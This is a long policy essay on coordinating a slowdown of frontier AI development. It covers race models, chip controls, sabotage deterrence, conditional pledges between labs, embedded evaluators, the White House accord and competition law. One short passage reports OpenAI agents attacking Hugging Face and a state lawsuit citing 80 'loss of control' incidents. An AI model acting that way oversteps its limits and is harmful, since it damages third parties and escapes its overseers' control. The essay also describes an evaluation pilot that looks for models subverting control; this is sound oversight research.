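With these speeds, the developers do better on average when all are reckless if the risk of disaster is below 1 − 1/1.5, or 33 percent. Above 1 − 1/(3 × 1.5), or 78 percent, caution spreads by itself. Between these two thresholds, everyone would be better off if all were careful, but recklessness spreads.

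Before each race, the two developers can promise each other to be careful. The promise takes effect only if both make it, and nobody punishes a developer for refusing. If one developer breaks the promise, the other can slow the cheater down but loses some speed itself.

When the risk is in the lower part of the middle range, the most successful developers make the promise, keep it if their rival has made it too, and punish rivals that break it. They are reckless against anyone who refuses to promise. Even so, recklessness is less common than when developers can punish each other but can't make promises. When the risk is low, developers that openly refuse to promise do best. Han and colleagues count this as a success because sanctions haven't held back useful innovation.

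Much depends on how much an honest developer slows itself down by punishing a cheat. In the favourable case, the cheat's speed falls from 1.5 to 0.5 and the honest developer's from 1 to 0.7, so the honest developer ends up faster. In the unfavourable case, the cheat's speed again falls to 0.5 but the honest developer stops completely, and some cheats survive. An institution outside the race can punish without slowing itself down, and the model gives similar results when one does.

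Some developers in Han and colleagues' model always punish and others never do, so none of them decides whether to carry out a threat. A developer can also keep its own promises while leaving the punishment to others, and real governments would be tempted to do the same. Their punishments might also be too slow, since trade sanctions that take years to hurt would do little to stop a breakout that will succeed in six months. Disasters in the model harm only the reckless developer, so Han and colleagues are less concerned about recklessness than someone worried about a shared catastrophe would be.

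These sanctions seem best suited to companies within one country. A court or regulator could enforce a contract between two American labs, and both labs would know this before they signed. No such authority could enforce an agreement between the United States and China.

### Withholding chips

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that the supply chains for advanced chips are so fragile that powerful states could block them for months or years. Withholding chips is also less likely to start a war than bombing a data centre, but it doesn't switch off the chips a cheat already has.

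Gan estimates how much time a leader would gain by slowing the follower. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for chip controls, lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3. Halving the rate at which it learns from the leader lengthens the catch-up time to 14.9 months. Better security at the leading labs might therefore delay a follower more than reducing chip exports would, though the opposite could be true if the follower relied mostly on its own research.

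Another weakness of withholding chips as a threat is that China would face American export controls under Amodei's plan whether it cooperated or cheated, so the controls would give it no reason to cooperate. Washington could offer to relax them for as long as China complied, which would give China something to lose. But China would also have more chips for a breakout, which would shorten the response window.

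### Benefits for members

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager analyse a pact in which a laggard does no research of its own and receives some of the leader's discoveries in return. The leader passes on one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either breaks the deal, both race from then on.

Paying the laggard in cash not to race can fail where sharing discoveries works. With cash, the gap widens until the laggard can no longer threaten to catch up, and the leader can safely stop paying. A laggard that foresees this starts racing before it falls too far behind, and a leader that expects this may never offer the deal. Sharing discoveries keeps the laggard close enough to race, so the leader has a reason to keep its word.

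The deal may work only if the gap between the leader and the laggard is the right size. In one of their examples, the laggard must be exactly two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, it would rather race, and if it is three or more behind, the leader would rather stop sharing. Both sides therefore need to know roughly how far apart they are, but AI developers have good reason to hide this.

Stafford and Trager also consider a laggard that does secret research while still receiving the leader's discoveries. The leader learns of this only if the research causes an accident. The deal can still work if the decisive breakthrough is probably far off, because the laggard would have to spend a lot on research for a small chance of winning. Cheating is more tempting when the breakthrough is close, so sharing benefits would be most useful early in a race.

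The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a partial precedent. In its first draft, the United States and the Soviet Union sought only to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Countries that could have built such weapons objected, and the final text of 1968 promised them help with peaceful nuclear technology. In the early 1960s, President Kennedy had warned that the number of nuclear-armed states could increase vastly within a decade. *The IAEA Solution* counts only nine today, though about 40 countries are able to build nuclear weapons.

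It is hard to say how much of this the bargain caused. American security guarantees also persuaded allies to do without nuclear weapons, and some research finds that countries receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek a bomb. Similarly, AI methods that a leader shares to help another country's hospitals might also help that country's weapons laboratories.

Safety methods would be less risky to share, and the benefit could be large. Gan considers a case in which the leader pauses for a year and both countries then run their programmes to the end. If the follower adopts half of the leader's progress on safety, the chance of a catastrophe falls from 94 to 47 percent. But because the leader gains so much from sharing these methods, the follower wouldn't believe a threat to withhold them. To reward compliance, the leader needs to share something it would be willing to withdraw, such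 as access to its commercial models.

### Threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to sabotage any rival project that threatens to give its owner control of the world. They want to turn this into a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). States would start with covert sabotage and, if that failed, escalate to open cyberattacks and then strikes on data centres and other targets. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a moratorium would hold without such threats, and want each side's readiness to carry them out to be common knowledge.

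The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) echoes mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither nuclear power will attack because the other would destroy it in return. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that MAIM differs because states would act before a project was finished instead of retaliating afterwards.

A state that threatens sabotage has to say what would provoke it. Hendrycks suggests that the trigger be thousands of AIs doing AI research without people. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this is very late to act, and that a country could approach the trigger so gradually that no single step seemed to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put months or years between the trigger and superintelligence. They also think a threat can work without an exact line. For example, American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack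 could bring a nuclear response, and no one has tested how destructive it would have to be.

The comparison with cyberattacks only partly answers the objection. Everyone would notice a power grid failure, but the automation of research is harder to see because it happens gradually inside private companies.

Sabotage might not stop a project, either. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. If a saboteur corrupts a training run, the developer can return to a saved copy. In war games where the United States and China covertly sabotaged each other's AI projects, both commonly continued at a slower pace. Hendrycks and Khoja are more confident that sabotage would work, because frontier data centres are too large and too hot to hide easily underground and security at most labs is lax. But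 their argument applies to projects that everyone can see. A country breaking an agreement would probably use a smaller, hidden cluster, which its rival would have to find before attacking.

Sabotage also gets harder as labs improve their security. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that for sabotage to remain possible, security would have to be strong enough to keep models away from groups such as terrorists, yet weak enough for rival states to watch and disrupt each other's work. Labs have many other reasons to protect their models, so they are unlikely to stop at that level.

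Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raise a different objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A country loses its AI programme whether it gives the programme up or has it sabotaged, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to stop. This is a strong argument against relying on threats alone. It is weaker where there is an agreement, because a country that complies also benefits from its rival's restraint, which it would lose by cheating.

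A government might not go through with an attack on a nuclear power. It might well use a computer virus, but it would hesitate to use missiles. MIRI thinks that delaying a project would be too mild a punishment to deter a state that hoped to dominate the world. If so, the threat would have to include targets unrelated to AI, which would greatly increase the danger of war.

Making the threat common knowledge would also be difficult. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that this kind of deterrence works only if the important decision-makers already believe in the threat. In a crisis, some of them may not have heard of it. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that sabotage is less reliable than nuclear retaliation, partly because a victim may not know who attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the risk of sabotage deters a country regardless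 of who is responsible. But a developer that mistakes sabotage for a faulty chip learns nothing about the threat. A state could prove it has a cyberweapon by demonstrating it, but its rival would then know what to fix. Missiles are easier to display, but a state's willingness to use them is more doubtful.

Such a threat might be more credible if it applied to something both sides could see. MIRI suggests drawing the line much earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or at large concentrations of computing power. That would mean giving up some of the benefits of advanced AI. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that fear of sabotage will push states to accept inspections, after which they could agree on more exact limits. MIRI finds this circular, because a state needs to know what its rival is doing to make a precise threat, and it would learn this from the inspections.

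A false alarm would also do far more harm if the response were sabotage than if it were one of the others. A country that restarts its programme by mistake puts both sides back in a race, but one that bombs a data centre by mistake could start a war. Governments would therefore want better evidence before attacking, and might not get it within the response window. This makes restarting the more believable first response to a breach, with an attack reserved for a project that seems close to a decisive lead.

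### Parties outside the agreement

If American companies agreed among themselves to pause, they would be in the same position as a leader that pauses alone. Gan uses an estimate that Chinese developers are four to eight months behind. If that is right, the American companies would have perhaps a year before China caught up.

If the United States and China both paused, the outsiders would be developers in other countries, who are mostly further behind and have fewer chips. Gan gives a formula for a follower that learns nothing from the leaders. If it is L months behind and has a share k of the leader's compute, it reaches the frozen frontier after

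(12 / ln 2) × ln[1 + (1 − 2^(−L/12)) / √k] months.

The table shows the results for two sizes of outsider, and how long each would take if it could get no more chips after the pause began.

| | A tenth of the compute, still growing | A tenth, no new chips | A hundredth, still growing | A hundredth, no new chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **6 months behind** | 11 months | 16 months | 24 months | 4 years |
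| **12 months behind** | 16 months | 27 months | 31 months | 7 years |
| **24 months behind** | 21 months | 41 months | 37 months | 11 years |

Even a small outsider could catch up, or come close, during a three-year pause if its compute kept doubling every six months. Real outsiders would probably catch up faster, because they can learn from published research and download other people's models. Without new chips, they would take much longer. Chip controls therefore work better for holding back distant outsiders over many years than for responding to a sudden breakout by a close rival. Controls on outsiders would also be more credible, because the United States and China would both want them and could watch each other enforce them.

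Hendrycks and colleagues also want to keep advanced chips away from rogue actors, such as terrorists. But those denied chips could include a nuclear power. Hendrycks and Khoja give the example of Russia, whose AI programme is weak, and warn that such a country might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. A pause would make such a war less urgent, since nobody would be about to win the AI race. But cutting Russia off from chips for a decade might make it feel threatened again.

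Some people would go further than chip controls. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, called for a moratorium whose members would be willing to destroy a non-member's data centre with an airstrike. Others would rather make membership attractive. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, most of the main suppliers of nuclear technology began to require customers to join non-proliferation agreements, and *The IAEA Solution* cites research finding that this persuaded some countries to sign. Offering chips and models only to members could attract countries in the same way, provided that non-members couldn't buy them elsewhere.

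The members could also keep advancing slowly. An outsider with a hundredth of their compute would advance at about a tenth of their full speed once it had the same capabilities, so they could stay ahead by advancing together slightly faster than that. Or they could stop completely and agree beforehand how close an outsider may come before they restart. If they left that decision until later, each would wonder whether the other was using the outsider as an excuse to restart.

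## Conditional pledges between companies

A conditional pledge looks like the safest promise a company can make in a race, because it never obliges the company to stop alone. Suppose A promises to stop if B stops, and B promises to stop if A stops. Both keep their word if they both stop, but also if they both race, because then neither promise's condition has been met. A company breaks its promise only if it keeps racing when the other has stopped.

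The two pledges therefore rule out the result that each company fears most, but both equilibria of the stag hunt remain possible. The pledges also reveal little about the companies that make them, because a company that expects its rivals to race whatever happens loses nothing by offering to stop if they stop.

### Breaking the tie

One company can break the tie by dropping its condition. Once A stops unconditionally, B's pledge obliges B to stop too. But A gets 0 if B breaks its pledge, and A attached the condition to avoid that outcome.

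Companies can more safely make each promise conditional on the others' signatures than on their stopping, because signing doesn't bind a company until every company has signed. For example, five developers could agree that each will halt training on 1 March if all five have signed by 1 February.

A public trigger can also coordinate companies. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that when a developer's model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, that developer pauses the related work and the other developers pause too. They resume only once they meet certain safety thresholds. The paper describes four versions, which rely on public pressure, an agreement among the developers, a shared auditor or the law. The shared auditor offers the cleanest way to coordinate, because all the developers have agreed to pause if any model fails and can learn of a failure from a single announcement.

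Treaties often take effect only after a minimum number of states have joined. The Paris Agreement on climate change required 55 parties responsible for 55 percent of emissions, and met that threshold in less than a year. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states. It has never taken effect because several of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Requiring every party to join protects those that do, but it lets any one party block the agreement. In an AI race, it matters which companies join as well as how many, because five small developers joining would not make up for Google staying out.

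None of these mechanisms removes the temptation to sign and then keep training in secret, so the agreement would still need inspectors and a penalty for cheating.

### A mechanism for conditional promises

Economists have turned the idea into a formal procedure. In the mechanism that Reischmann and Oechssler (2018), in *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings*, describe, each participant states the smallest number of contributors, k, that would make it willing to contribute too. The procedure then selects the largest group whose members' conditions all hold. With five developers, and "contributing" meaning that a developer stops, it works like this:

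| What the five developers say | Who stops |
|---|---|
| 3, 3, 4, 5, 5 | All five |
| 3, 3, 3, 5, never | The three that said 3 |
| 3, 3, 4, 5, never | Nobody |

Suppose there are five developers, and each one that stops loses 5 but gives all five, including itself, a benefit of 2. Without the mechanism nobody stops, since a developer would lose 5 to gain 2. If all five stop, each gets 5 × 2 − 5 = 5. A developer that says "3", meaning it will stop if at least three developers do, including itself, can't lose, because if it has to stop it gets at least 3 × 2 − 5 = 1.

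Reischmann and Oechssler call a risk-free message like this "unexploitable". They prove that if people send only such messages and keep switching to ones that serve them better, every stable outcome is Pareto efficient, meaning nobody can gain without somebody else losing.

An efficient outcome may still leave some developers racing. If three say "3" and two refuse, each refuser gets 6, more than the 5 it would get if everyone stopped. The other three can't pressure them, because any one that raised its demand would end the deal and lose its own gain of 1. In an AI race, two developers that carry on might be enough to cause the disaster.

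The refusers do well here because even a partial slowdown benefits them. If stopping helped only when all five companies did it, "5" would be the only safe message, and a company that held out would get nothing. So conditional pledges may work best where a single racer would cancel the benefit of the others stopping. But the companies would have to agree that they were in this situation, and one that thought the danger was small would still hold out.

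Laboratory evidence is encouraging. In *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism*, Reischmann (2015) tested a related version of the mechanism in repeated play and found that people contributed significantly more when they could set conditions than under ordinary voluntary giving. Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos (2022) extended the mechanism to a more general setting in *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods*.

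In such experiments, each player's message determines their contribution, so nobody can promise and then refuse. AI companies would need someone to enforce their pledges. That party could also keep the pledges secret until enough companies had agreed, so that no company would reveal it was willing to slow down when its rivals weren't.

### Safety frameworks with an exit

AI companies were already making a kind of conditional pledge before 2026. Their safety frameworks, which set out the precautions a dangerous model requires, often let a company relax those precautions if its rivals are less careful. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment wouldn't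 meaningfully increase the overall risk.

Anthropic's policy had a similar clause, which applied if a rival was about to cross a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic promised that if it lowered its own safeguards in response, it would acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework presented its measures as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would protect society only if all relevant developers adopted something similar.

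Under these clauses, the companies start with restraints in place, so none has to adopt them first. But each company decides for itself whether a rival has fallen short. If one company relaxed its safeguards because it wrongly concluded that a rival had dropped theirs, a third could cite the first company's change to justify relaxing its own. OpenAI's duty to announce an adjustment would make the change common knowledge, but the announcement might also trigger the other companies' clauses.

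At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would favour a pause if every other company and country joined it, and he said he thought so. Amodei also wanted more time, but thought an enforceable agreement with geopolitical adversaries would be very hard to reach. If the United States didn't sell chips to China, he said, the contest would be between himself and Hassabis, and he was confident that they could work it out. Their answers made it public that both men would prefer a slower race. But neither had defined a pause or named a date, and their condition covered the whole world, so neither could be shown to have broken a commitment.

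A month later Anthropic loosened its own 2023 pledge to pause if its safety measures couldn't keep up with its models. Under the version of its policy that took effect on 24 February 2026, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Critics worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that would cause alarm.

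Anthropic's reasoning fits the stag hunt, in which nobody should stop alone. But the new policy lets the company continue when rivals are close behind, which is when a pledge to pause matters most. Together with its offer in June, the policy means that Anthropic would stop if it were well ahead or if the others verifiably stopped too. The change also made it common knowledge that a company can rewrite a voluntary pledge if it accepts some bad press, which makes the next pledge harder to rely on.

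### The July letter and the September essay

*Pacing the Frontier*, the July letter from employees of AI companies, contains no pledge. According to the letter, every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone (text reproduced by the blogger Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, told Fortune (2026) that "they don't want a pause" but do want the option of one.

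Some went further. Axios quotes Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, comparing the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". The letter showed staff at each company that many people at its rivals shared their concern, and it may make turning down a workable agreement more awkward for their employers. But the signatories promised nothing, so there was no commitment to verify or enforce.

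Amodei's essay of 12 September went beyond the letter by making one unconditional promise, that Anthropic would give embedded evaluators ongoing access whatever its rivals did. The essay left limits on the rate of progress to a second step, which requires the whole industry to coordinate. Amodei calls the evaluators the key to making any promise about pace verifiable, so it makes sense for companies to let their claims be checked before they agree on limits.

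Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and said OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-level access. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Neither had endorsed the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* also counts Hassabis among the plan's supporters, but reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown.

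This exchange shows how one company's unconditional move can lead a rival to follow. Anthropic went first and OpenAI promised to match it, perhaps because admitting a few outsiders is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model. Nobody made a similar first move to slow AI development that day.

Who proposes a slowdown can also affect whether rivals trust it. Karpf argues that when Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. If everyone slows down by the same amount, the leader stays in front. Rivals could therefore share Amodei's fears but still suspect that his terms favor Anthropic.

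### Pauses that nobody matched

OpenAI has slowed down without waiting for other companies to do the same. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Altman said the incident had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios. OpenAI paused again in September after further incidents.

No rival is known to have paused in return. Google kept releasing models that autumn. Anthropic's six-week delay to its next model came later and wasn't part of any exchange with OpenAI. One reason may be that OpenAI paused to repair faults in its own systems, so a competitor without those faults could see the pause as OpenAI's problem. OpenAI also had not invited anyone to join the pause or said what it would do if they did.

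To draw others into a pause, OpenAI could instead have announced that it would stop for two weeks regardless, and for another ten if Anthropic and Google stopped by the end of the second week. It would have risked pausing alone for only two weeks. Its rivals would have known what to do and by when, and evaluators inside each company could have confirmed that the training runs had stopped.

### What the embedded evaluators can see

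Anthropic announced its first evaluator within a week. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years. Anthropic is funding Accenture's part directly, though it thinks the money should eventually come from governments or a common pool. On the same day, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, called in a published letter for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They wanted evaluators to have no other significant business with the leading AI companies and no pay that depended on their findings.

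METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, followed in October. Its terms at Anthropic are the most detailed so far. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly object to without revealing what they cover.

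Other evaluators have fewer rights. Those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers investigate narrow questions and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in that tier by reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists the four organisations and sets out rules for access, staff discussions, disputes and publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models subvert attempts to align or control them. Apollo may explain publicly what limits OpenAI placed on its work. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will make two assessments centred on OpenAI's largest reinforcement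 learning run.

This is less than Altman promised. OpenAI gives assessors "some of the same internal resources" its researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but notes that OpenAI cites its commitments under a White House accord and not Altman's pledge. He takes this as a sign that the company may be retreating from the stronger promise, and hopes the pilot will lead back to it.

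Both companies can say they have let evaluators in, because nobody defined what matching Anthropic would mean. A similar dispute over a limit on training would be more serious, since a company that thought its rival had done only half of what it promised might do only half of what it had promised too.

METR has already shown that outsiders with enough access can measure a company's pace. In a study that began before the embedded programme, it examined Anthropic's data from mid-August to late October and interviewed staff. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic's chief executive was calling for the industry to slow down at the time. The speed-up didn't break his pledge, because he had not promised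 that Anthropic would slow down alone, but it gave rivals little reason to slow down first.

The measurement is too rough to verify a modest slowdown. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives METR's range as about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. If a company promised to slow down by 25%, METR might not be able to tell whether it had. A full halt to large training runs would be much easier to confirm.

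Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of what might hold progress back, so other companies saw less of the evidence than METR did. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, read the report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed a threshold its own policy set for "dramatic acceleration." She could say so in public, but METR had no authority to declare that a condition was met and that other companies now had to act.

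METR seems well placed to take on that role, since it works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. But Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR researchers working with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. The restriction protects trade secrets, but METR would need new permission from both companies to issue a joint finding. Critics also dispute METR's independence, pointing to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, though METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Those ties would make it easier for OpenAI to dismiss a finding that it had broken a promise.

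If Anthropic broke its promise by shutting METR out, METR could tell the public. Anthropic would then lose some of its reputation for safety, but no rival would be entitled to compensation.

### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September came closest to a public signing. Trump signed it with Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and each could see that the others had signed.

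The accord they signed has little to do with pace. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* lists its four layers: controls on a company's models, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and an independent committee of the board. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord makes each company responsible for "developing its own technology safely", and Trump said "whoever wins super intelligence wins" at the signing event.

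It therefore became common knowledge among the six companies that all of them accepted outside audits and none had promised to slow down. The audits themselves may be hard to compare. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord appoints no common auditor and sets no single testing method, so one company could comply by hiring a demanding evaluator and another by hiring a lenient one.

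The accord isn't legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. A company that ignored it would mainly risk embarrassment, although the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead customers about their promises. The consequences of an accident could be much worse. In November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which the state's attorney general called one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". Such lawsuits give a company a reason to be careful whether or not its rivals are, but they penalise companies for causing harm rather than for training quickly.

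### A common measure of progress

Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports that in November OpenAI released its perplexity scores over time and proposed the measure as a basis for safety standards across the industry. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so a lower score is better. Rivals could use the measure to set a shared limit, and Altman hoped that the field could agree to "common limits".

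Microsoft responded by disclosing that its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test, close to the score of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores are directly comparable because both models divide text into tokens in the same way and Microsoft used OpenAI's test set, with permission. Microsoft had not promised to make this disclosure, as its chief executive attended the White House signing but did not sign.

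A pledge based on perplexity could be quite precise. For example, OpenAI could promise not to train a base model that scored below 0.70 as long as Anthropic, Google and Microsoft did the same. An evaluator could test each new model. Unlike a compute cap, the limit would not weaken as training methods improved, because better methods lower a model's score just as more compute does.

But perplexity covers only pretraining. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite nearly three years of progress between them, because OpenAI made most of its gains in that period through training after pretraining and longer reasoning. Companies that accepted the limit could keep racing in both. Rivals can also see from the scores how close they are, which can make a tight race more dangerous. OpenAI acknowledged that it was giving competitors a clearer picture of its position but thought the need for shared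 measures outweighed this.

Anthropic had not matched the disclosure by the end of November. It had just sold shares to the public, and securities law restricted what it could say during a quiet period that ran until 14 December. Mowshowitz also reports that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Investors can sue over a false statement in a prospectus, so Anthropic would face a heavier penalty if this sentence were false than if something in Amodei's essays were. Anthropic's clearest public statement of its position is therefore a warning not to count on a slowdown.

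In his November essay, Amodei proposes legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own development, and pacing the frontier. He says Anthropic has voluntarily taken first steps towards following these principles and hopes to formalise them. A statute would give every American developer the same duty on the same date, so none would have to wait for the others.

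### Competition law

Unless a statute exempted them, American companies that agreed to slow down might be breaking the law. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually condemn an agreement between competitors to limit output without asking whether it did any harm. A company can face a criminal fine of $100 million or more, and an executive up to ten years in prison. Customers can sue for three times their losses.

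Courts don't accept the argument that competition itself is dangerous. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. Regulators have also acted against agreements about the pace of technology. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required.

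Unlike the carmakers, who held back a technology that protected the public, AI companies would be holding back one that might endanger it. That difference would help them if a court weighed the agreement's benefits against its harms. Courts often do this with safety standards, so common tests or rules for securing models would be easier to defend than a ceiling on training. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards", but he calls some of the coordination that would help with pacing "legally challenging".

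Even a public offer can lead to antitrust action. In 2006 the FTC took action against Valassis, a publisher of coupon inserts, after its chief executive used a call with analysts to make a rival a conditional offer to end their price war. A regulator would find it harder to object to a conditional pledge about safety than to one about prices, but lawyers may still advise AI companies to reduce their legal risk by keeping their pledges vague, which would make the pledges less useful to a rival deciding whether to stop.

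A company may legally slow down by itself, even if it hopes that others will follow, but rivals may not agree to slow down together merely because each would do so if the other did. Public reports from evaluators might help, since each company could respond to them without speaking to its competitors. But the companies would then lack the explicit agreement and shared date that make conditional pledges work.

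Competitors may also jointly ask the government for regulation. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* objects that such rules would protect Anthropic and other incumbents by imposing costs that newcomers can't afford. This objection is a reason to apply the limits only to the largest training runs, which newcomers can't afford anyway. The leader would still keep its advantage, because a limit that stops everyone's progress leaves the companies in the same order.

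The government can permit an agreement without passing a new law. Under the Defense Production Act, federal officials can sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and give those that follow the approved terms a defence against antitrust claims. Officials used this power during the Covid-19 pandemic to let companies coordinate the supply of medical goods. To use it for an AI slowdown, they would have to find that the slowdown served the national defence, which would be hard to justify for an administration that wants to win the race. A president's informal approval is not enough. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from oil companies, which had argued that federal officials knew of their scheme and had gone along with it. Trump's signature on the accord would therefore not protect the companies if they used their regular meetings to agree on a pause.

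## Whether governments would believe each other

A government can order all of its developers to slow down on the same day, which companies can't do for themselves. But no court or regulator has authority over two governments, so each has to judge the other's promise by what it can see of the other's interests, politics and laws.

### What would hold each side to its word

A promise is easiest to believe when keeping it plainly benefits the government that made it. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning American think tank, argues that China's Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and that an out-of-control AI could threaten this by causing chaos in the country. But the Party probably thinks it has its own labs under control and worries more about an American lab rushing out a dangerous model.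 In that case, Beijing would benefit from an American slowdown but see less need for a Chinese one, so it would have more reason to sign an agreement than to comply with it.

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, leads the American side in AI talks with China. In May he said he didn't think the two countries would be talking if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. A cap that froze both countries' models at their present level would preserve the American lead, giving the United States a reason to comply that China could see. Beijing might also conclude that Washington would abandon the cap as soon as China drew level.

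A leader who breaks a promise can lose support at home. But Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit. Xi Jinping doesn't answer to voters, and Chinese censors could keep a breach out of the news. In September 2015, he and President Obama agreed that neither government would support the online theft of companies' secrets for commercial gain. Security firms saw fewer Chinese break-ins over the following year, but by late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. Outsiders saw no sign that Xi lost support at home as a result.

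Putting a commitment into law can help it survive a change of government. An American treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, which would be hard to get for a deal with China. A president can make an agreement alone, but the next one can drop it, as Trump dropped Obama's nuclear deal with Iran in 2018. Even a treaty gives limited protection, since George W. Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without asking the Senate. Since 2023, a statute has forbidden presidents to leave NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or a new act of Congress, though no court has tested it. Congress could protect a compute cap in the same way.

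China abolished its presidential term limits in 2018, so Xi may still be in office long after Trump's term ends in January 2029. This makes a sudden change of policy less likely in Beijing for now. But no Chinese court would hold Xi to a promise he wanted to drop, and his successor could drop it just as freely.

Even a small yearly risk of reversal adds up. If A thinks there is a 10 percent chance each year that B will drop its promise, A's confidence that the promise will last four years is

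0.9⁴ = 66 percent,

just under the two-thirds that A needs in the stag hunt. If the yearly risk is 5 percent, A's confidence stays above two-thirds for seven years. An open withdrawal is less dangerous than a secret breach, though, because the other side can restart too. A new government might also want a stricter limit. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called on Congress to pause advanced AI development, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

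### Chips and control over developers

A government can also back its promise with an action it can't easily undo. For the United States, the obvious candidate is exporting chips to China. A licence for future sales is easy to cancel, but chips that have already arrived will stay there. Those chips could also help China break out of the limits.

American policy has been moving the other way. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that China can still buy Nvidia's H200 chip under licence but has ordered few of them. If China is building its own supply, as Bessent believes, the offer of American chips will matter less to it each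 year.

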